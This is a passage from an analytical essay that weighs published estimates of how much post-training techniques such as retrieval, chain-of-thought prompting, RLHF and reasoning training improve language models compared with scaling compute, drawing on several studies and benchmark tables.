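The gains from retrieval vary even more. RETRO connects a language model to a database of text. As the model writes, the system finds stored passages similar to the current text and gives them to the model to help it predict what comes next. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), the RETRO paper, describes how to add retrieval to a pretrained model by freezing its weights and training a small set of new ones on 3% as much text as the pretraining used. On C4, a collection of web pages, a 425-million-parameter model with retrieval added this way predicted text better than a 7.5-billion-parameter model without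 it, a CEG of about 17. Retrieval added almost nothing on a set of news summaries and a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

The survey's figure of 43 comes from Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, where the smallest model with retrieval beat the largest without it. RETRO's developers attribute the large gains there partly to leakage, meaning that the database contained text that overlapped with the test articles, which the model could copy. In a separate experiment on the same articles, retrieval lowered perplexity from 23.0 to 19.0 when the database held only Wikipedia, and to 3.9 with the full database. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) later found that the vast majority of RETRO's improvement came from tokens that overlapped with the retrieved text. Retrieval still helped on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens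 with the database, so the technique does more than copy, but 43 is not a reliable measure of its benefit beyond copying.

InstructGPT has the highest figure in the table and also some of the lowest. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 human demonstrations, then applied RLHF, and human judges compared the results. The demonstrations improved the judges' ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and RLHF then improved them more than a further 130-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two to get 3,900, although they suspect that combined gains usually fall short of the product. They also call the result overly optimistic, because RLHF trains a model to win this kind of comparison. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two summarisation benchmarks and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. InstructGPT showed little or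 no improvement on many other language benchmarks.

### How far "5 to 20 times" holds

Lifland, Becker and Campos re-examined these figures for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They wanted the gain on an average task rather than on the benchmark where a technique does best. For few-shot prompting, the survey lists a CEG above 26 on SuperGLUE, which combines several language tests. On eight other tasks, Lifland and colleagues found two CEGs above 200 and six between 1 and 2, so few-shot prompting would most likely help very little on a task picked at random from those eight.

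Lifland and colleagues lowered the gain for RETRO from 43 to 2, chain of thought from 9 to 3, Toolformer from 20 to 7 and InstructGPT from 3,900 to 30. They left few-shot prompting at 26, which looks generous given the six low values, and raised LATS from 10 to 20. Their rough rule was to count a technique at a fifth of its measured value if it helps with only one of five important kinds of task. Across the ten techniques in the table above, the median falls from about 21 to about 9. That is still a large gain, but the adjustments are guesses. Lifland and colleagues say that their write-up contains a lot of guesswork and that an "average task" is not well defined.

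Besides the selection problem, six of the ten estimates use a badly undertrained model as the large one, which inflates the CEG. That model is the largest PaLM for chain of thought and the largest GPT-3 for Toolformer, WebGPT, few-shot prompting, the verifier and InstructGPT. The largest GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. RETRO has the opposite error. Its smallest model was trained on over 2,000 tokens per parameter, far more than was efficient, so its compute overstates what a model of that quality needed.

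Comparisons between model families are even less reliable. On Natural Questions, Toolformer gets a CEG above 7 because it beat OPT. But plain GPT-J also beat OPT, by 12.8% to 11.4%, so the same rule would give GPT-J a CEG above 7 with no enhancement. Plain GPT-J also beat GPT-3 on Dateset, which would give it a CEG above 20. In German, Toolformer scored far above GPT-3, but Davidson and colleagues sensibly recorded no gain because it had not improved on GPT-J. If they had always made that check first, Toolformer would still show a large gain in accuracy on Dateset, but neither GPT-3 nor OPT would be a meaningful baseline for measuring it. The arithmetic and factual results are more reliable because GPT-3 did outscore plain GPT-J on those tasks.

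The other estimate that Davidson and colleagues say compares models from different families is for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on several benchmarks. OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues guessed that it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the geometric midpoint, about 10. The CEG of 10 therefore depends mostly on their guess about ChatGPT's training compute.

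The figure for LATS also depends on undisclosed training compute and on the score used for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 86.9% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. Lifland and colleagues found four published scores for plain GPT-4, ranging from 67% to 87%. With the highest score, GPT-3.5 with LATS does not beat GPT-4, so the bound of 10 no longer holds. LATS's developers confirmed to them that it costs about 168 times as much to run as a single answer, twice the survey's estimate.

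In some cases the baseline already includes much of the technique. The WebGPT figure comes from comparing models that could all use the browser. Giving them eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing helped more than increasing their size from 13 to 175 billion parameters, so the CEG is more than 13. This measures the effect of the extra demonstrations but not of the browser itself. For self-generated data, by contrast, the baseline is very weak because the plain models had not been fine-tuned for code. In a related experiment, a small model learned from puzzle solutions written by a larger one. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% with unchecked solutions and to 38.2% with solutions checked by a Python interpreter, so almost half of the larger improvement came simply from training on this kind of puzzle.

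Given these problems, "5 to 20 times" is a fair summary of how the techniques did on favourable benchmarks with the models of the time, but it is probably too high for an ordinary task. Most of the figures are lower bounds, so a few of the true gains on the chosen benchmarks may well be larger. However, a lower bound on a favourable benchmark is not evidence of the gains on tasks that the original papers left out.

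### The recheck of chain of thought

Davidson and colleagues checked their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, which came from PaLM, against other data. On GSM8k, the prompting helped the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters did, a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9. On a puzzle that requires joining letters from several words, it helped the smallest PaLM more than a 67-fold increase in parameters did. Gains on other mathematics and common-sense benchmarks were smaller.

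The second estimate uses results that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023. A line through the scores of the 52- and 175-billion-parameter models without the prompting gives the size a plain model would need to be to match the 52-billion-parameter model with the prompting.

| Benchmark | CEG of chain of thought |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.2 |
| LogiQA | 1.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.4 |
| ARC (easy) | 1.4 |
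| ARC (challenge) | 1.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 2 |

None of these figures is close to 5. The calculation assumes that both models were trained on the same amount of text. Lanham and colleagues do not state this, but a moderate difference would not raise the figures to 9.

The recheck changed both the tasks and the models, so it can't show which change caused the drop. Running the newer models on GSM8k would have helped settle this. The only mathematical dataset in the recheck was AQuA, where the calculation didn't give a usable result. The recheck is therefore good evidence that chain of thought helped far less than a ninefold increase in compute on ordinary questions, but it provides almost no evidence about mathematics.

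Lifland and colleagues got similarly small figures for majority voting, with CEGs between about 1.4 and 2 on five mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. They estimated the effect of extra compute from two different Google model families, a weakness their calculation shares with the Toolformer estimate. Even so, their figures are far smaller than those for majority voting with Minerva on MATH.

### No controlled test so far

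Davidson and colleagues described a better study, and Lifland and colleagues presented their write-up as preparation for such experiments. The code for many of the techniques was freely available, so researchers could in principle fix a base model and run each technique, alone and in combination, on the same benchmarks. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have remeasured the survey's CEGs this way. Later work has instead applied the measure to new techniques. Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning training, for example, again compares existing models.

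Lifland and colleagues came to doubt that such experiments should report a CEG. They tentatively recommend tracking raw scores instead, especially over long periods, because a high CEG may only mean that extra pretraining has stopped helping. Measuring a CEG also requires counting compute consistently across kinds of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out one way to do this. For pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, it uses the usual six operations per parameter for each token. For reinforcement learning, it adds up the compute for generating the model's attempts, scoring them with a reference copy of the model, and updating the weights.

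## Gains from reasoning training, estimated from pairs of models

The survey by Davidson and colleagues predates o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI released in September 2024. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI published the main estimate of how much reasoning training adds. They also worked from existing models, but paired each reasoning model with the ordinary model its developer had probably built it from.

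They first fitted a sigmoid to OpenAI's GPT models, as described earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 at its high reasoning setting had a CEG of about 9 over GPT-4o, the model it was probably trained from. They repeated the calculation for other versions of o1 and for o3, and also used two mathematics benchmarks, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. The CEG estimates, including some for Anthropic's Claude models, fell between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

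Ho and Berg think these reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. The CEG doesn't include this extra compute, but counting an extra 20% would only lower a tenfold gain to about eightfold.

Ho and Berg also compared the average raw scores of reasoning and ordinary models on the benchmarks that Epoch tracks. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative writing. Ho and Berg suggest that developers can train models more easily for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Benchmarks overrepresent tasks of that kind, so reasoning training could well leave more than a tenth of real work unimproved.

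### Training or longer thinking

A reasoning model differs from its counterpart both in its training and in how much it writes before answering. Ho and Berg separated the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lets users switch "extended thinking" on or off. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. If so, the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off comes from the training, and any further gain with thinking on comes from the longer reasoning.

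Training and extended thinking contributed about equally. Since CEGs multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each. But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Extended thinking increased the output by another factor of 10 to 20.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord attributes more of the gain to longer reasoning. He plotted the same Claude scores against the number of tokens the models wrote. Claude 3.7's scores rose steadily with length, and Claude 3.5 was only slightly below the same line, so the two models would have scored nearly the same at equal length. Most of the improvement required reasoning up to about 30 times as long. Neither estimate fully separates the effect of training from the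 effect of length, because the training taught the model to make good use of the extra length.

The split matters because developers pay for training once and can spread that cost over more users, but they pay to run the model for every answer. Ord estimates that reasoning training added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. Getting their full performance multiplied the cost of each answer by about 30, and the leading developers already spent more on running models than on training them.

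More reinforcement learning can replace some of this thinking, but Ord argues that it takes a much larger increase in compute to get the same gain. In OpenAI's launch charts for o1, a hundred times the inference compute raised accuracy on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times the reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since each tenfold increase in training gave roughly half the gain, going from 20% to 80% would take four such increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the training compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this fairly well, with four tenfold increases across o1 and o3 raising accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

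Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Earlier research suggests that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times the inference compute, or three tenfold increases. By his comparison, reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, so its compute would have to grow a millionfold.

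Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that much of the gain depends on longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000 figure. That figure comes from slopes read off a few points, and better algorithms have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since o3. In one published comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one. Epoch also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, for about a third of the cost. This is good evidence that today's abilities won't stay expensive, but the best performance available now still requires long and costly reasoning.

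### Weak points in the tenfold estimate

OpenAI has not said which model o1 started from. Ho and Berg thought it very possible that o3 was built on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share the GPT-4o base, which would make the OpenAI pairs valid comparisons. The Claude pair relies on Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of Claude 3.5, but an upgrade could include much besides reasoning training, and any other improvement would inflate the CEG.

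The method also needs several models with known compute from the same developer, and few developers qualify. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a curve, and Epoch had no compute estimates for Gemini. The Claude compute figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Epoch imputed from the model's benchmark scores. If that figure went into the Claude estimate, the calculation is partly circular, because it is meant to relate scores to compute. For Claude 3.7, Epoch's range is 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold uncertainty about as large as the estimated gain.

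Contamination could push the estimate up if the reasoning models had seen more of the test problems in training. The fitted curve pushes it down because it counts gains from better pretraining methods as gains from compute. Ho and Berg call the estimates highly uncertain but still see fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks, which seems right. A gain of about 10× is plausible for mathematics and science questions, but we can't distinguish it from 4× or 25× with these data. Newer data have not settled the matter. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, still lists "roughly 10×" for early reasoning models and finds too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

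### New abilities or more reliable ones

A higher score could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the main method of reasoning training.

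With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than their base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook the trained ones on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

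Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and for 24 of them, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The pattern also held for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They concluded that the training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. In contrast, a small model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because it had learned something from a stronger model.

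The CEG is normally calculated from single-attempt scores. If it were calculated from pass@256, the CEG of reasoning training would be below 1 for these models. Users still get the full benefit if they have only one attempt or no way to pick the right answer out of 256.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the inference from falling totals. It tracked individual problems through training and found that the model learned to solve a fair number that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model stopped solving others at the same time, which hid the gain. When the training updates came only from problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The losses may therefore come from training too long on problems the model can already solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*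 (2026) also found that a better single-attempt score can hide the loss of problems the base model could sometimes solve, though it tested only one model family on two mathematics benchmarks.

New abilities are also harder to distinguish from more reliable ones on long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve a 50-step problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. It can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach before, without having learned any new kind of step.

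Studies of models' internal workings have produced evidence for both sides. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's final output but left its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. These findings concern different things, so both could be right.

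*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the problem. It makes the model more reliable on problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the model can do. This fits the evidence better than the view that it does only one or the other. The negative results of Yue and colleagues come from fairly small models and short training runs, and they left open whether more training would change the outcome. Epoch AI thinks it does at larger scale, citing long software tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of extra thinking.

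### Reasoning training becomes expensive

Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Because the later stages were so small, a developer could expand them tenfold with little effect on the total cost. OpenAI has said that o3, announced only a few months after o1, used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* takes this to mean reasoning training alone.

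Epoch thinks OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. As a rough illustration, suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new post-training methods, a model could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't post-train GPT-4.5 in the same way because it lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments.

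DeepSeek has published more about its training compute than most developers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU hours of post-training against 2,664,000 of pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports post-training compute of more than 10% of pretraining compute, a share at least 50 times as large. The share was much higher for Composer 2.5, which Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, built from another company's open model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the resulting model's compute to the additional training.

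| Model | Later training as a share of pretraining compute | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% | All post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 20% | Reinforcement learning, Epoch's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | under 1% | Reinforcement learning, Epoch's estimate |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | under 0.01% | Reinforcement learning, Epoch's estimate |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 100% | Reinforcement learning, Ord's reading of a launch chart |
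| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | over 10% | All post-training |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | about 570% | All training added to Kimi K2.5 |

The figures don't all measure the same thing, and some models can still be trained for reasoning with few resources. Llama-Nemotron and Phi-4-reasoning first learned from the written reasoning of other companies' models, so their low figures leave out much of the work behind their abilities. The same is true of DeepSeek-V3, which learned from a version of R1. The share has clearly grown at the frontier, but nobody outside the laboratories knows by how much.

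Reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing at that rate. When it is 1% of pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by about 9%. When the two are equal, as they seem to have been for Grok 4, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. Epoch AI expected the fast growth to last little more than a year from September 2025, and Ord expected one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 that would add little to total compute.

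Spending a larger share of compute on reinforcement learning isn't always better. In small controlled experiments, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the best share for reinforcement learning in a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. But for larger models, extra pretraining sometimes raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model, in which pretraining keeps the largest share and the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls.

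Most of the enhancements in the 2023 survey used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, so it was reasonable to treat their compute as negligible. The compute for early reasoning training was almost negligible too, but for the newest kind it is not. Suppose a reasoning model matches an ordinary one with ten times its pretraining compute. If the reasoning training used as much compute as the pretraining, the ordinary model took five times as much total training compute. If the two were in the same proportion as in Composer 2.5, it took only about 1.5 times as much.

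## Controlled tests of prompts and tools

Two models that differ in reasoning training usually differ in other ways too, which is one reason the tenfold estimate is so uncertain. Prompts are easier to test because a researcher can give one model the same questions with two different prompts. The weights stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the prompt or from how the grader reads the output. Tools can be tested the same way. Tests of general-purpose prompts found large gains in 2022 and mostly small ones since.

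### How the techniques work

In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains solved examples and the model continues their pattern. A prompt without examples is called zero-shot. Chain-of-thought prompting originally changed only the examples, by adding the intermediate steps to each answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the following prompt, slightly shortened here.

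| Part | Few-shot | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? | The same |
| Example answer | 11 | He started with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many does it have now? | The same |
| Model's output | 27 (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. |

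The example, which contains nothing about apples, only gets the model to write down intermediate results that it can use in the next step. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step", as Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*.

Automatic prompt optimisation searches for a better prompt by trial and error. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) describes a typical version. A program runs the current prompt on a set of training questions and collects the ones the model gets wrong. It gives the prompt and the failures to a language model, which proposes revised prompts. The program scores these on a second set of questions, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Finally, it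 tests the chosen prompt on questions not used in the search, because a prompt picked from many candidates may have scored best partly by luck.

### Chain of thought in 2022

Wei and colleagues tested chain of thought on five families of models. The table gives the percentage of problems that Google's PaLM models solved on three sets of arithmetic word problems. Both prompts contained example problems with answers, but only the chain-of-thought prompt showed the working.

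| Parameters | GSM8K, few-shot | GSM8K, chain of thought | MAWPS, few-shot | MAWPS, chain of thought | SVAMP, few-shot | SVAMP, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 15.1 | 16.8 |
| 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 61.8 | 80.3 | 48.2 | 46.7 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 79.2 | 93.3 | 69.4 | 79.0 |

On GSM8K, chain of thought made no difference to the smallest model's score but roughly tripled the scores of the other two. The 62-billion-parameter model with chain of thought also beat the 540-billion-parameter model without it, by 12 points on GSM8K and by one point on MAWPS. The CEG of about 9 is based on this comparison. The larger model without chain of thought still scored higher on SVAMP and two other arithmetic tests.

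Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, although the middle-sized PaLM model, which is smaller than that, also improved on some tests. Small models often got worse, as when a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K. They wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning, which led to wrong answers.

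The gain also depended on the problem. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt on the single-step problems in MAWPS, but changing the prompt raised its score on the multi-step problems from 42.2% to 94.7%. Outside mathematics, the same change lowered the largest GPT-3's score on a test of common sense by six points.

To find out why the technique worked, Wei and colleagues tested variants of it on LaMDA, another Google model. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3% with chain of thought. When it had to write a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, it scored 6.4%. When it wrote its reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The benefit therefore came from writing the reasoning steps before the answer.

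The wording of the examples mattered less on arithmetic. Versions written by different people scored from 11.1% to 17.6%, all well above the baseline. But on a task of tracking whether a coin was heads up, one person's examples gave 99.6% and another's gave 71.4%.

### Gains mostly in mathematics and logic

By 2024, chain of thought was the usual advice for almost any hard question. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested that advice by collecting 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences that year. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it.

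They then ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 datasets and found the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while scores on tests of common sense and reading comprehension barely changed. The split also appeared within MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response.

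This agrees with the earlier recheck of chain of thought and covers far more models. Sprague and colleagues point out that even the small gains overstate the technique's benefit, because a model that reasons step by step uses more computation than one that answers immediately. A fair comparison would let the second model use the same amount of computation in another way, such as voting over several prompts.

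The 66.9-point gain in 2024 was measured against a prompt that told the model to answer immediately. Sprague and colleagues note that by then ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already reasoned step by step by default on such problems. The test measures the benefit of reasoning, which is large in mathematics, but a user who simply asked the question would already have had most of that benefit.

### Smaller returns on later models

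Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School separated these two baselines in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They gave eight models the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond with three prompts: an instruction to answer directly, an instruction to think step by step, and no instruction. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per model and prompt.

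Telling models to think step by step, rather than answer directly, raised the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. The smallest gain among the five ordinary models, those without reasoning training, was 4.4%, for GPT-4o-mini, and could have been chance. The scores of the three reasoning models hardly changed. Those of o3-mini and o4-mini rose by about 3%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 3.3%. The instruction made answers take 35% to 600% longer for the ordinary models and 20% to 80% longer, or 10 to 20 extra seconds, for the reasoning models. Many of the ordinary models wrote out some reasoning even without the instruction.

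Gemini 1.5 Pro got 17.2% fewer questions right on all 25 attempts when it reasoned step by step, a drop that a single run would not have shown. The longer answers helped with some hard questions but introduced occasional mistakes on easy ones. Penn Today reports that in a separate Wharton test, telling six models to act as an expert in the subject gave no consistent gain in accuracy.

A newer model with a simple prompt can also outperform an older one with an elaborate prompt. Microsoft researchers developed Medprompt for GPT-4. For each medical exam question, it finds similar questions with worked answers to include in the prompt, asks for step-by-step reasoning, and takes a majority vote over several runs, shuffling the answer options each time. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo using Medprompt with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, given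 only the question. On the 1,273 questions of MedQA, GPT-4 Turbo scored 81.4% with five ordinary examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. o1-preview scored 96.0% and cost less to run than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

This comparison changes the model as well as the prompt, so it doesn't show that Medprompt had stopped working. To test that, Nori and colleagues tried Medprompt's parts on o1-preview, with three runs of each. Adding five solved examples to the prompt significantly lowered the model's MedQA score. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly, and the majority vote helped on every benchmark. An instruction to reason for longer also raised scores, so reasoning training had mainly removed the need for examples and left some other kinds of prompting useful.

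Pushkin and colleagues found that examples could lower the scores of much smaller models too. They tested models on GSM8K and averaged the results over ten runs. Mathstral-7B, which was trained for mathematics, scored at most 74.2% with examples from the benchmark's training set, compared with 83.8% with no examples and 86.1% with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Both the phrase and the examples still helped Llama-3.1-8B, which had no special training in reasoning. It scored 67.3% with the question alone, 81.4% with the phrase and up to 80.3% with examples.

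Examples in a prompt help partly by teaching the model a format that the grader can read. Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one example. The model scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's own format, and 86.9% when they instead prompted the model to return only its final number. A study that used only the first method could have reported a large gain from adding more examples, even though most of that gain came from formatting.

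The decline varies by developer. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested five ways of prompting on 218 Python programming tasks, using an older and a newer model from each of three families. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the benefit of elaborate prompts shrank or turned negative. Qwen2.5 still gained substantially from examples in the prompt, and results for the Mistral models were mixed. All six models date from 2023 and 2024.

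### Tests on models of 2026

The broadest test on recent models comes from IBM. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (Cruz-Benito and Faro, 2026) tested 16 models on 350 quantum programming tasks. Each model attempted every task once with each of seven prompts. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available that spring.

| Prompt | Average over 16 models |
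|---|---|
| Default instructions, no examples | 55.4% |
| Minimal instructions, no examples | 54.0% |
| Detailed instructions, no examples | 50.8% |
| One example | 56.7% |
| Three examples | 57.1% |
| Five examples | 57.8% |
| Chain of thought | 56.3% |

On average, chain of thought slightly beat the default prompt. It was the best of the seven prompts for three of the 16 models. Cruz-Benito and Faro describe it as harmful for the other 13, which is too strong, because they compared it with whichever other prompt had done best for each model. If all seven prompts were equally good, each would come first for only about two models by luck. Some models do seem to have done worse with chain of thought, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lost 11.1 points. GPT-5.5 did best with the default prompt, at 83.1%, and lost 3.7 points with chain of thought.

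Some of the loss came from basic coding errors. With chain of thought, the models' programs produced 343 syntax errors and references to undefined names, compared with 122 when the prompt contained five examples. The difference is about 4% of the 5,600 programs written with each prompt, so it could account for the whole gap between the two prompts, though some of those programs would have failed anyway.

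Each model's best prompt beat its average across the seven prompts by at most 5.8 points, while the strongest models outscored the weakest by about 50 points. The examples all came from introductory tasks, so examples closer to each task might have helped more.

Smaller tests on the GPT-5 family gave similar results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had GPT-5 predict which of two research ideas would work better. Adding three examples to the prompt changed its accuracy by less than one point at each of three reasoning settings, while moving from the lowest setting to the highest added about three points. In *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026), GPT-5-Nano solved 49.2% of 248 resource allocation problems with the basic prompt. Extra reasoning or a second pass raised this to 50.0%, while explicit warnings lowered it to 45.7%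 and one solved example lowered it to 44.4%.

### Why the gains shrank

Most of these studies attribute the decline to developers now training models to reason. If so, an instruction to think step by step should help models without reasoning training and do little for the rest, and forbidding a model to reason should still hurt its performance. The Wharton results and the contrast between Llama and Mathstral fit this explanation well. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano wrote worse code with chain of thought, and suggests that training had already taught them to plan without writing the plan out. The IBM results fit less well, because two of the three models that did best with chain of thought, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were reasoning models, and they scored 3 to 4 points higher with it than with their next-best prompt.

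Another explanation, that the benchmarks have become too easy, accounts for at most part of the pattern. A model that already scores 95% has little left to gain from any technique, as the one-step problems showed in 2022. Nori and colleagues suspect that o1-preview had reached the practical limit of MedQA, where some questions have wrong or ambiguous official answers. But if easy benchmarks were the whole explanation, the gains should return on harder tests, and so far they mostly haven't. GPT-5 scored around 60% on the research forecasts and GPT-5-Nano about 50% on the allocation problems, yet the prompts didn't improve either score. A ceiling also can't explain why examples sometimes lower the score.

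Newer models may also follow plain instructions better. In 2022, examples were often the only reliable way to show a model what kind of answer the user wanted. A model that can follow a one-line request no longer needs them, and copying their style may distract it. Pushkin and colleagues call this a trade-off between guidance and distraction. If this explanation is right, examples in the model's own style should do less harm, and they did. Mathstral scored up to 83.6% with examples it had written itself, almost the same as with none. The explanation also predicts that examples will still help when they contain information the model lacks.

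These causes can all operate at once, and the existing studies can't show how much each contributes because newer models differ from older ones in all these respects. A cleaner experiment would run the same prompts on one base model before and after reasoning training, using a test that is hard for both versions. For now, trained-in reasoning is the best-supported explanation for why "think step by step" has lost most of its value.

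### What a prompt can still change

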